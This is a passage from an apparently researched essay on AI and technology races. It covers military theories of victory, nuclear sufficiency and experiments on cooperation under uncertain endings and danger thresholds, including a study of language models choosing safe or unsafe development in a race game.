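Views of the danger are also changing, possibly in favour of restraint. VandeHei says that China's leaders worry little about AI escaping human control and more about threats to their own rule. But The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers warn about. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that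 the *Qiushi* article doesn't call for slowing down and may not represent a change in policy. The same month, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to establish some "joint guardrails" for AI.

Public statements of peaceful aims are weak evidence by themselves. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, published in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, Liang (2026) asks whether the leading powers can compete and cooperate without their rivalry turning into domination or permanent confrontation. Both a sincere government and one that wanted its rival to slow down would welcome that article. Similarly, both peaceful and aggressive countries send the peaceful message in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

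The last objection is that a country which wrongly doubts that it is in a race may lose it. Jervis argues that British leaders, believing that mutual fear had helped cause the First World War, were too ready to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. In the first table, the two possible mistakes, rushing against a careful rival and being careful against one that rushes, each lower a country's payoff by 1. People who expect a decisive finish line think the second mistake would be far worse.

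A country with a large enough margin of safety can reduce that risk by waiting to see what its rival does. Jervis describes a disagreement over whether the United States should rush to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country would remain safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while advocates thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets built the bomb first.

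## What military doctrine says about defining victory

The two sides in the hydrogen bomb debate disagreed about what the United States needed to be safe, and therefore about how much risk it should take to build the bomb first. Military strategists try to settle such questions with a theory of victory, a stated account of what winning means and why the chosen actions should achieve it. Their concern is escalation, in which a war grows more destructive than anyone intended. They say little about accidents during development, so any lesson for technology safety is an inference from what they say about escalation.

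### What a theory of victory must contain

*On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue* (Roberts, 2020) starts with a dictionary definition of a theory of victory, "a plausible set of principles for overcoming an enemy", but Roberts, a former Pentagon official, wants more than this. A strategy usually lists goals, actions and tools without explaining why the actions should achieve the goals. Roberts wants planners to write that reasoning down so that its assumptions can be tested. The reasoning may turn out to be only a slogan, such as "peace through strength", or wishful thinking about the enemy.

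A usable theory of victory therefore needs an end state, a causal path to it, and a reason for the opponent to accept it. Bartholomees (2008), in *Theory of Victory*, explains why acceptance matters, using an idea from the Prussian theorist Clausewitz:

R = M × W

An enemy's power of resistance is the product of its means and its will, so resistance ends if either falls to zero. Bartholomees thinks the means never quite reach zero, because one enemy soldier with a knife may always be willing to fight on. In practice, then, wars end when the losing side gives up.

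A patent race ends differently, because the winner gets the patent whether or not the losers agree. If a country reached AGI first, its rivals could keep building their own. That achievement would end the competition only if it left them unable to continue or gave them a reason to stop.

Bartholomees calls victory "an assessment, not a fact". Two sides can assess the same war differently, whereas in a race for a single prize, one side's win is always the other's loss. When the 1973 Arab-Israeli War ended, Israel had cut off one of two Egyptian armies and could have destroyed it. But the Egyptians had crossed the Suez Canal and stood up to Israel, so President Sadat could persuade them that they had won, and later make peace.

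Aims can also change during the fighting. According to Bartholomees, governments' goals in the First World War grew as their military effort did, until the peace settlement had almost nothing to do with the original dispute. A government that had stated its aims in 1914 could at least have seen how far it had moved from them.

### Gray's argument and its critics

The American strategist Colin Gray argued for a theory of victory in *Nuclear strategy* (1979). If deterrence failed, he warned, the president would have to surrender or go on without a clear strategy. Gray asked how a government with no war aims could decide how to use its nuclear weapons or which forces to buy. He wanted planners to work out how nuclear weapons could serve specific political objectives in a limited war, according to *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Potter, Buchanan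 and Wesson, 2026).

Many people thought that planning to win a nuclear war was itself dangerous. Roberts quotes President Kennedy's warning that the fruits of victory in such a war "would be ashes in our mouth". He also cites the just war scholar Cian O'Driscoll, who reports the argument that talk of victory encourages escalation because a side trying to win fights harder.

Roberts agrees that nobody can win an all-out nuclear war. He replies that a good theory of victory has to include limits. It should protect interests the enemies share, prepare for a lasting peace, and explain why the opponent would stop before using every weapon it has. He thinks that without such a theory, the United States might have to give up important interests or escalate more than necessary.

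Roberts's account of how Russia and China might fight the United States shows how a definition of victory can shift. At first, the attacker measures victory by the territory it has seized. If the United States fights back, the attacker tries to split it from its allies, and then to make its intervention so damaging that other countries stop trusting American power. Each of these aims adds to what the attacker counts as victory. As a last resort, when its invading forces or its government may not survive, it makes a limited strike on the American homeland. Although this escalates the war, the attacker drops its earlier measures of victory and settles for having "taught the United States a lesson" and survived.

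### Five ways to win a war over Taiwan

In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, compared five theories of victory for a US war with China over Taiwan. *U.S. Military Theories of Victory for a War with the People's Republic* (Heim and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024), a talk on the study, defines the theories. *Denial Is the Worst Except for All the Others* (Heim, Burdette and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024) defends the researchers' ranking of them.

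| Theory of victory | Why China would stop fighting | Escalation risk or other weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | It can no longer fight | Could provoke nuclear use by threatening the government's survival |
| Brinkmanship | The United States seems willing to run greater risks | High, because the threat is escalation itself |
| Military cost imposition | The war costs more than Taiwan is worth | High, because painful attacks invite retaliation |
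| Devaluing | Taiwan no longer seems worth taking | Unlikely to persuade China, whose political interest in Taiwan is lasting |
| Denial | It can't take Taiwan, and more fighting won't change that | Lower than the alternatives, but not low |

Of the five theories, dominance is the closest to a traditional finish line, but Heim and colleagues reject it because a nuclear power that has lost its army can still annihilate the winner. Under the other four, China could keep fighting, and the aim is to persuade it to stop.

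Cost imposition faces a "Goldilocks challenge" because attacks have to hurt China enough to change its mind but not so much that it escalates. In 1980 the US joint staff doubted that US forces could stop a Soviet invasion of Iran, so it proposed striking Soviet targets elsewhere. When a senior official asked which targets, the planners found that only major escalation would hurt the Soviets enough to outweigh Iran's value to them, and it might start a world war. Cost imposition can also be slow. NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo in 1999 took 78 days to work against a much weaker country.

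Denial would mean destroying the ships and aircraft that China needed for an invasion, and then giving its leaders a chance to stop. Heim and colleagues compare this to the Falklands War, which Argentina ended once it realised it couldn't hold the islands. Britain did not insist that Argentina renounce its claim. Heim and colleagues recommend similarly narrow aims over Taiwan, such as preserving its de facto independence without a formal settlement, because an opponent is more likely to accept defeat if the terms are tolerable.

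OODA Loop's *RAND Researchers Explore Scenarios for a U.S. Victory in a War* reproduces the study's warning that a future president may have to choose a riskier theory of victory than denial if the Pentagon doesn't build the necessary forces in time.

### How a definition of winning sets the time for safety

The same reasoning can apply to a technology race, although the RAND researchers don't discuss one. Suppose a country is six months ahead of a steadily advancing rival and has to pause its own progress to do extra safety work. How long it can pause and still win depends on how it defines winning.

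| What the leader means by winning | Longest pause it can afford |
|---|---|
| Being at least a year ahead | None, since it is already six months short |
| Staying ahead | Just under 6 months |
| Keeping the rival from getting a year ahead | Just under 18 months |

The technology and the rival are the same in every row, so only the leader's aim changes the figures. A leader that hasn't decided what winning means can't work out any of these figures, and may act as if it can't spare a single month. But defining victory helps only if the aim is modest. A leader with the aim in the first row can state its goal precisely and still have no time for safety.

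The aims also differ in whether both competitors can achieve them. Only one country can be ahead, so if both are determined to lead, at least one will always be behind and in a hurry. But both can keep the other from getting a year ahead. This second aim is the nearest equivalent to denial, and a rival has a reason to accept it because the rival doesn't have to lose.

The example assumes that a one-year lead would be decisive and that both countries can measure the gap. If a one-month lead were enough, the defensive aim would allow a pause of just under seven months instead of 18. If any lead could be decisive, the defensive aim would allow no more time than trying to stay ahead. Defining victory modestly therefore does less to protect safety when competitors believe that even a tiny lead could get them past an unknown, decisive threshold.

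### Competing without an end

Some doctrine gives up the idea of a final victory. Andrew Marshall, a RAND analyst who later ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, wrote *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets* in 1972. In its preface, available in German as RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets*, he describes the arms race as a prolonged contest. He argues that the United States should assess the nature of the contest, clarify its own goals and become a strong competitor.

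In a conversation excerpted on Bookmate, Marshall complained that American officials justified their spending as an answer to Soviet spending. The United States had a plan for nuclear war, which he called "a catastrophic spasm", but no plan for long-term competition. He wanted it to use its strengths against Soviet weaknesses instead of reacting to Soviet strengths. He and a colleague had noticed that the German invasion had left the Soviets inclined to spend heavily on air defence, so they might put money into radars that could otherwise have gone to missiles.

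This approach could be dangerous in a technology race where everyone shares the risk of disaster. If one laboratory makes competition more expensive for another, the second may spend less on precautions, and any resulting accident may harm the first too. Marshall's preface doesn't address that problem.

Marshall's approach needs a way to tell whether a country is competing well. In *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future*, Shishko (1979) compares the Pentagon to a firm facing competitors and says the Pentagon must periodically assess the competition to decide what to produce. Such assessments can show whether a country's plans still make sense, but not that it has won.

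The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Competition Continuum* (2019), a doctrine note without binding force, describes a world of "enduring competition" in place of one that is either at peace or at war. Rivals can cooperate on some matters, compete on others and fight over still others, all at the same time. In such a competition, the note explains, the armed forces never finally win or lose, but are always "in the process of winning or losing". It replaces victory with three levels of ambition for competition short of war:

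- Enhance: improve the country's relative advantage and achieve its objectives without starting a war.
- Manage: keep the existing advantage and prevent further gains by the rival, improving the position only when this is affordable and doesn't endanger other interests.
- Delay: get the best result that limited resources or policy allow, accepting that the rival may gain ground.

The *Joint Concept for Competing* followed in February 2023. The Pentagon didn't release it, but a third party posted it online and a spokesperson confirmed its authenticity to DefenseScoop. An excerpt in Small Wars Journal's *Joint Concept For Competing* (2023) calls strategic competition "an enduring condition to be managed, not a problem to be solved". According to CSIS's *The U.S. Joint Chiefs New Strategy Paper on Joint Concept for Competing*, the introduction quotes former secretary of state Henry Kissinger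 as saying the goal is "less victory than persistent strategic progress".

Progress here means gaining influence, advantage and leverage over other countries. None of these has an obvious unit of measurement, so officials can disagree about whether they are making progress, and any purchase can look like a gain. CSIS praises the theory but complains that the Pentagon's budget process has degenerated into "shopping lists" from each military service.

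### What endless competition does to acceptable risk

This doctrine has conflicting implications for safety. According to the 2019 note, declaring a state of war justifies risks "far beyond what would normally be acceptable". People may reasonably accept such risks for a few years, but not for decades. A 1 percent annual chance of disaster adds up to about 4 percent over a four-year war and 33 percent over a 40-year competition. Planners who expect the competition to last therefore have good reason to insist on ordinary safety standards. But officials may treat the competition as an emergency for as long as it lasts and never return to those standards.

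Measuring success by relative advantage can also make precautions look like failures, because lost ground is easier to see than a prevented accident. The note does allow a government that chooses to manage or delay to hold back in order to reduce the risk of escalation or save resources, but warns that its position may continue to weaken. To apply this to safety, a government would have to count the danger of an accident as well as the danger of war.

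Giving up on victory doesn't necessarily reassure a rival either. In *The U.S. Updates Its Cold-War Era Competition Strategy Against China*, Zhao (2019), a researcher at a Chinese military academy, interpreted the note as "competition strategy 2.0", an update of the American strategy against the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union collapsed, so Chinese officials might well suspect that a competition described as endless is meant to end the same way.

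### Deciding how much is enough

A competitor in an endless race can also choose its own stopping point. Under a policy of sufficiency, a country acquires enough of something for a stated purpose and then stops, even if its rival has more. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, applied this idea to nuclear weapons. By the late 1960s, he judged American forces sufficient if they could absorb a surprise attack and still destroy about a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He thought this threat would deter an attack.

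Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who worked on these calculations at the Pentagon, published them in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). They estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching their targets would kill 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 76 percent of industry. Using 800 would raise these figures only to 39 and 77 percent, because most of the remaining people and factories were too spread out for more warheads to make much difference.

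To turn such a target into an arsenal, planners have to allow for losses. If D warheads must arrive, a fraction s survives the enemy's attack and a fraction q of the survivors reaches its targets, the country needs

N = D/(s × q).

With D = 400, s = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the country needs 1,000 warheads. If the rival learns to destroy three quarters of them in a first strike, the requirement doubles to 2,000. If the country instead moves its warheads to submarines and 80 percent survive, it needs only 625. The rival affects the requirement only through its ability to stop warheads from arriving, so a larger Soviet arsenal doesn't by itself require a larger American one.

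Richardson's equations show why this could calm an arms race, even if only one country adopts sufficiency. In the runaway example described earlier, suppose one country decides what is sufficient and stops reacting to the other. Its spending then settles at 10, and its rival's at 30. The race in this example would also stabilize if the country kept reacting to its rival, but less than a quarter as strongly as before.

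But a government can always decide that it needs more. Arms Control Wonk's *What's the Objective in a Nuclear War?* says that the Nixon administration accepted sufficiency in place of victory. The 1972 arms agreement with the Soviet Union still allowed many weapons aimed at the other side's forces, and the idea that victory was possible regained support under President Reagan.

At a press conference in Moscow in July 1974, Kissinger asked what strategic superiority was and what it meant with so many weapons on both sides. "What do you do with it?" he asked. This question is a useful test of any proposed lead, because a government that can't name a use for superiority has little reason to take risks for it. Kissinger later attributed the remark to fatigue and exasperation.

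Sufficiency works best when a competitor's purpose doesn't depend on being ahead. A country that wants AI to improve its hospitals can decide what is good enough without looking at its rival's systems. A country that wants to protect its computer networks has to keep up with its rival's ability to attack them, although it may not need to match everything else the rival builds. A company seeking a larger market share can't use sufficiency unless it will settle for a fixed share.

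### Asking AI competitors what happens after they win

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern Branwen puts Kissinger's question to people who favour an AI race. Gwern supposes that the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China, and asks, "Then what?" China would know that AGI was possible, could copy or steal much of the method, and would have strong reasons to hurry.

Gwern lists some things the United States might do with its lead: sabotage Chinese AI programmes by hacking, seek UN approval for air strikes, share the technology to buy China off, or just enjoy a year of rapid economic growth. He asks advocates to say which they would choose and why a government would go through with it. He doesn't accept asking the AGI for a solution as a plan, since it might recommend an option that people had already refused to consider.

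The goals that officials and advocates have proposed so far are incomplete as theories of victory. David Sacks's goal of an 80 percent market share is measurable, but it gives China no reason to stop competing for the rest. Aschenbrenner's goal of a decisive military advantage amounts to dominance, which Heim and colleagues reject as a theory of victory against a nuclear power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a deterrence system that is closer to denial, because it is meant to convince every country that an attempt to build superintelligence would fail.

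An advocate of racing could reply that the United States needs no plan for using AGI, because its only aim is to keep China from getting a decisive advantage first. That aim is reasonable, but it usually justifies keeping up rather than sprinting ahead. It justifies a sprint only if even a brief lead might be decisive, and then the advocate should be able to explain what China could do with such a lead.

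Gwern may also be asking for more certainty than anyone can have. Roberts quotes the Prussian general Moltke, who warned that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. But without predicting every move, a theory of victory can still state which outcome would be good enough and what evidence would show that the plan was failing, so that people know when to reconsider the risks.

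Competitors may carry on after their original reason for racing has gone. Gwern gives the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme whose stated purpose was to build an atomic bomb before Hitler did. He argues that its leaders should have asked what came next once they knew that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival programme. By then the United States had no race to win, but it built the bomb anyway, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to want one too.

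## What experiments show when the end or the danger point is uncertain

A theory of what competitors should do may not predict what they will do. The Manhattan Project's leaders, for example, carried on without a serious rival. Economists test such theories by paying volunteers to play simplified competitions. Most volunteers are students playing for small sums, so the results can't show how often a company or government would cut corners. Experiments are better at showing which rules make people more careful, because an experimenter can change one rule and leave the rest alone.

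### Cooperation without a known last round

Standard theory predicts that cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma breaks down if the players know which round is the last, and that it can survive if they don't. Dal Bó (2005) tested this in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of his sessions, a volunteer rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. The chance of another round was zero, one half or three quarters, so games lasted one, two or four rounds on average. In the other sessions, games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, and the players knew the length in advance. Matching the lengths matters because expecting a longer game might itself make people cooperate more.

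| Percentage of players who cooperated | Random ending | Known ending |
|---|---|---|
| One-round games | 9 | 10 |
| First round, games averaging two rounds | 31 | 13 |
| First round, games averaging four rounds | 46 | 35 |
| Fourth round, games averaging four rounds | 35 | 11 |

In the fourth and last round of a game with a known ending, people cooperated about as rarely as in a one-round game. Many seem to have expected this, since they were already less cooperative in the first round than people in games with a random ending. The gap widened as people played more games. Cooperation in the fixed four-round games fell from 32 percent in people's first game to 21 percent in their tenth, while in the random games of the same average length it rose from 40 to 46 percent.

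Dal Bó also checked whether people respond to the exact payoffs. In one version of the game, a player earned 65 points if both cooperated, 100 for defecting alone and 35 if both defected. By the formula used earlier for the two laboratories, cooperation can last only if the chance of another round is at least

(100 − 65)/(100 − 35) = 0.54.

In the other version, players got 75 each for mutual cooperation and 45 each for mutual defection, which lowers the minimum to 0.45. When the actual chance was 0.5, both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds in the first version and 19 percent in the second. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* reports a later experiment in which each person played between 23 and 77 games. Cooperation also fell to low levels there wherever theory ruled it out.

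But 19 percent isn't much. An open-ended future made restraint more common, but not usual. Even with a three-quarters chance of another round, when cooperation was an equilibrium in both versions, both players cooperated in only about a quarter of rounds and both defected in almost half.

Normann and Wallace (2004) found weaker effects in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*. They paired 80 students, and each pair played one long game under one of four rules.

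| What the players knew about the ending | Cooperation in the first 22 rounds |
|---|---|
| It comes after round 22 | 42 percent |
| It comes after round 22 or later | 51 percent |
| After round 22, each further round has a 1 in 6 chance | 60 percent |
| After round 22, each further round has a 5 in 6 chance | 61 percent |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but with only ten pairs for each rule and wide variation between pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Under the known ending, one pair cooperated in all 44 of its choices and another in only one. The near-tie between the last two rules is harder to reconcile with the theory, which allows cooperation only under the last. The known ending did cause a significant drop in cooperation, but only in the final three rounds.

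Dal Bó's students played up to ten games under each rule, while Normann and Wallace's pairs played only one. In a 2011 version of their paper, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma*, Normann and Wallace suggest that people may need to repeat the whole game before they reason backwards from its end. Governments and AI companies get little practice at finishing races, so a known finish date might harm their cooperation less at the start than theory predicts, with most of the harm coming shortly before the end.

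A similar breakdown occurs in races with a visible finish. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) describes a patent race experiment, published by Silipo in 2005, in which players could choose their investments together or separately. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started at different points, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish.

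### Effort when a lead carries over

Breitmoser and colleagues ran races in which players could build up a lead, unlike in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each round starts afresh. Players invested in uncertain research over an indefinite number of rounds and could win several prizes along the way. Their behaviour was much less sensitive to the exact settings than theory predicted. An early version of the paper, *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races* (2006), reports that one player became an entrenched leader in three of the four versions of the race, all except a control, and that players invested too much on average.

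Breitmoser and colleagues found that rivals invested most when they were close to each other in the race. They could explain most of the pattern by assuming that people make mistakes, but make them less often when the mistakes would reduce their payoff more. This assumption was simpler than another they considered, that players disliked losing to someone.

The players in this experiment eased off once one of them had pulled clear, although Hörner's theory allows a comfortable leader to work harder than two level competitors. This is evidence against the strongest claim about endless races, that the pressure never lets up. If the same happened with a dangerous technology, the pressure to skip precautions would be worst between close rivals and would fade as a leader became established. However, the experiment included no precautions to skip, and investment cost the players money but couldn't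 cause a disaster.

Kassab and Xie found the same link between closeness and effort in races with a visible finish. Their 94 participants ran 470 races in pairs, each to 16 knowledge points. In each round a player could buy no points, one point for 0.2 or two points for 0.8, and both players gained an extra point if both invested. The first player to reach 16 points won a prize of 20, which the players shared if they got there together.

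| Position at the start of a round | Average effort, long races (scale of 0 to 2) | Average effort, short races |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |

Players who began with a head start won about 95 percent of the time. In theory, a two-point head start also prevents much waste, because the follower gives up immediately and the leader can proceed with little effort. The pair would then earn a combined 17.2, the maximum possible. If they started level, both would compete at full effort and earn a combined 10.4 out of a possible 16.8. In practice, followers gave up less readily than the theory predicts, and some races with a head start were wasteful too, but significantly less so than races from a level start.

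In Kassab and Xie's theory, effort should depend only on the gap between the players, not on the distance to the finish. But people tried harder in the short races, where they began halfway to the target. That would fit the idea that people try harder when a visible finish is near. The evidence is weak, though, because the overall difference appeared in sessions that began with the short races but not in those that began with the long ones.

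*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which the length of the competition had a clearer effect. This experiment was closer to an endless race as defined here, because players earned money in every round according to who was ahead. A leader received 200 points a round and a follower received nothing. Level players received either 100 each or nothing, depending on how fierce the experimenters made the competition. Players could buy a chance of moving up a step, and the price rose steeply with the chance.

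After each round, the game had a 10 percent chance of ending in some sessions (the long version) and an 80 percent chance in others (the short version). If the follower never caught up, a lead won in the first round would therefore pay for an average of ten rounds in the long version and 1.25 in the short one. When they started level, the 86 participants responded to this difference by buying a chance of success about 9 percentage points higher in the long version. Fiercer competition also raised that chance, by about 10 points in the long version and 6 in the short one.

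This result differs from Dal Bó's, where players became more cooperative when the future grew longer. The reason is probably that a lead carries over in this game, so a longer future makes the lead more valuable, as in the conflicts that Skaperdas and Syropoulos studied. An endless race may therefore strengthen both the motive for restraint and the motive for speed, and we can't tell from Dal Bó's results alone which will be stronger.

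### An AI race that can end after any round

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment in which two participants play companies racing for technological supremacy. In each round, both choose Safe development, which moves their company one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so it averages nine rounds.

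In every round, each player earns 1 unit if both play Safe and 2 units if both play Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 units and the Safe player earns 0.6. At the end of the race, the player who has taken more steps receives 100 units, worth £2. Tied players split the 100 units. A player who wins or ties may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment.

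For a race that happens to last nine rounds, these rules give the following expected earnings.

| What a player does | Maximum risk 10 percent | 60 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe, against the same | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe, against the same | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe, against a rival who is always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

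A single Unsafe choice beats a careful rival, and it is an excellent bet even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, because one Unsafe choice in nine adds only 10 percentage points to the chance of a setback. As in the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a player who is ahead by any margin wins everything. If both players reason this way in every round, they end up with 7 each in the most dangerous treatment, when they could have had 59.

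This setup is a reasonable small-scale model of a race with a hidden finish line. The prize goes to whoever is ahead at a moment nobody can predict, and a lead lasts until the rival catches up. It differs from the usual picture of such a race because chance determines when it ends, regardless of what the players have achieved.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Before collecting data, they registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and they expected people's taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, to influence how often they played Unsafe. Both predictions failed. Participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and their taste for gambling had no significant relation to their choices.

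The researchers then added the 10 percent treatment, in which people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other two treatments may not reflect the lower risk, because it was no longer significant in analyses that took account of nationality, age, sex and taste for gambling. South Africans made up 69 percent of the added group, compared with 23 and 43 percent of the other two. Raising the payoff from mutual recklessness from 7 to 27 had changed nothing, so it seems unlikely that people were weighing up the danger carefully.

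The rival's last move did seem to matter, though this finding comes from exploratory analyses that the researchers chose after seeing their predictions fail. In the most detailed analysis, when a participant had just played Safe and had an average lead or deficit, the odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. That would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent.

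The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out what participants had done in the first round. After a participant had played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly reversed, with bigger leads associated with more Unsafe choices. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the effects of the rival's last move and the participant's position both narrowly missed significance.

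Even the stronger finding doesn't prove that one Unsafe choice caused the next, because both players' choices depend on everything that has already happened in the race. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this. They tried to explain the results with a model in which successful strategies spread by imitation, including two strategies that copy the rival's last move. When the pressure to imitate success is strong, the model predicts almost universal Unsafe play at 10 and 60 percent and almost none at 90 percent, which is far from what people did. The model fits the results better only when its players behave largely at random.

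The penalty in this game also favours recklessness in one respect and caution in another. A setback harms only the player who has it, so a rival's accident never hurts a careful player. Because losers face no setback, a player who expects a rival to always choose Unsafe can do well by losing narrowly. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, eight Unsafe choices and one Safe one bring 16.6 units for certain, more than twice what a tie is worth. Coming second in a race to build something catastrophic would not protect a company from the harm.

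If people do copy their rivals' last moves, the fourth view gains some support, because one competitor's mistaken fear can then start a run of unsafe choices by two people who would both have preferred to be careful. Such copying would also help explain why outside inspection might matter more than warnings about danger. But these participants all knew that their rivals had the same goal and instructions, so the experiment can't show what happens when two competitors want different things, or when one wrongly believes it is in a race.

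### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave this race to seven AI language models, each playing against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. Google's three Gemini models chose it between 73 and 83 percent of the time. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano was the closest model, at 54 percent.

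Players with similar averages behaved differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' opening moves into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. It played Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas people played much the same way whether the maximum was 60 or 90 percent. GPT-5-nano very rarely played Unsafe in two-player races, but in races with three to five players it took more risks when behind, choosing Unsafe 33 percent of the time in last place and 20 percent in the lead.

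The models were also sensitive to their instructions. They chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often when told that their company's executive liked risk than when told the executive avoided it. Among people, measured taste for risk made almost no difference. When GPT-5-nano was instructed to take more risks, its response to position reversed, and it chose Unsafe more often when leading than when behind. That pattern may not be a response to position, because choosing Unsafe often makes a player more likely to be in the lead.

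It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and an expected payoff only 17 percent. When they showed it the arithmetic for the current round, it played Unsafe 61 percent of the time, up from 52 percent. So we can't infer from the experiment how people or companies would behave under a hidden finish. It is more informative about delegation. Two companies in identical positions could end up with very different safety records because they had left the decision to different models or described the task in different words.

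### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Uncertainty about a danger threshold works differently from uncertainty about when the competition ends, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose ten players can each contribute money to prevent a disaster that would cost each of them 50, and they know it will happen unless they contribute 100 in total. If everyone else contributes 10, a player who contributes only 9 saves 1 but loses 50 in the disaster. No player therefore has a reason to hold back, as long as each expects the others to pay.

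If the required total could instead be any whole number from 51 to 150, with equal probability, each unit contributed within that range reduces the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point. That reduction is worth 0.5 to the player who pays for it and 5 to the group. A player who holds back a unit saves 1 and loses 0.5. The uncertainty therefore turns the coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player holds back even though all ten would be far better off if together they contributed the full 150.

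Uncertainty about the damage has no such effect. If the required total is known to be 100 but each player might lose either 20 or 80 in the disaster, with equal probability, a player who holds back the last unit still expects to lose 50.

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this reasoning with groups of volunteers in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Groups were generally able to avoid a threshold when they knew where it was, and not knowing how much damage it would do made little difference. When they didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed. Their 2014 paper, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*, reported that behaviour changes sharply at a certain degree of uncertainty. In the example above, that point comes when the required total has 50 possible values, because each unit is then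 worth exactly what the player pays for it.

Barrett and Dannenberg also found that people contributed more when there was an uncertain threshold for disaster than when damage built up gradually with no threshold. Both situations are prisoner's dilemmas in theory, so the fear of a sudden disaster seems to make people contribute more than the payoffs alone would justify.

Better science might narrow the uncertainty before it is too late. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Their groups began with a very uncertain threshold, and some later received a warning that narrowed its range. A warning accurate to within 10 percent of the threshold increased cooperation and made disaster less likely, though not reliably, while one accurate to within 30 percent did not help. The invented example shows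 the same difference. If the players learn that the required total is between 90 and 110, each unit is worth about 2.4 to the player who contributes it. If they learn only that it is between 70 and 130, each unit is worth about 0.8, so a player still does better by holding back.

For technology races, this means that the two kinds of uncertainty have opposite effects. Not knowing when the competition will end can help rivals cooperate, as it did for Dal Bó's students. Not knowing where the danger begins removes the sharp penalty for going slightly too far, which is what deters each rival from doing so. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* know exactly how much capability is safe given current safety knowledge, and they would probably find it harder to hold back if they had to guess. They would also risk falling behind in the race if they held back, whereas players in the climate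 experiments who contributed more than the others only lost some money.

### A direct test of the finish line

None of these experiments isolates how knowing where the finish is affects how careful competitors are. Fernández Domingos and Han used the same ending rule in all their treatments, and the experiments that varied the ending did not include a safety choice. Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race could be adapted to test this, with a setback that harms both players so that it resembles a shared catastrophe.

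One group would know that the race ends after nine rounds. A second would face the present random ending, which also gives nine rounds on average. A third would keep the random ending, but instead of a final prize, whoever was ahead in each round would receive about 11 units, which comes to the same total. Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of hiding the finish, and comparing the last two would isolate the effect of replacing the prize with payments in every round.

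The views predict different results. If an endless race makes restraint possible, the third group should be the most careful. If it makes players always skimp on safety, that group should keep choosing Unsafe for as long as the players stay close in the race. People who believe in a hidden decisive line should expect unsafe choices throughout the second group's races, and a surge of unsafe choices in the last rounds of the first group's races, when a rival has no time to respond. To test the fourth view, the experimenters could pay one player only for its own steps, with no reward for being ahead, and vary whether the other player knows this.

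## What happened to safety in past technology competitions

Nobody has run that experiment, but governments, companies and scientists have competed in real races whose finish lines ranged from obvious to nonexistent. The stakes were far higher than in a laboratory game, and conditions were far less controlled. The races also differed in secrecy, politics and money, so an accident in one of them may have had little to do with its finish line.

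### The space race

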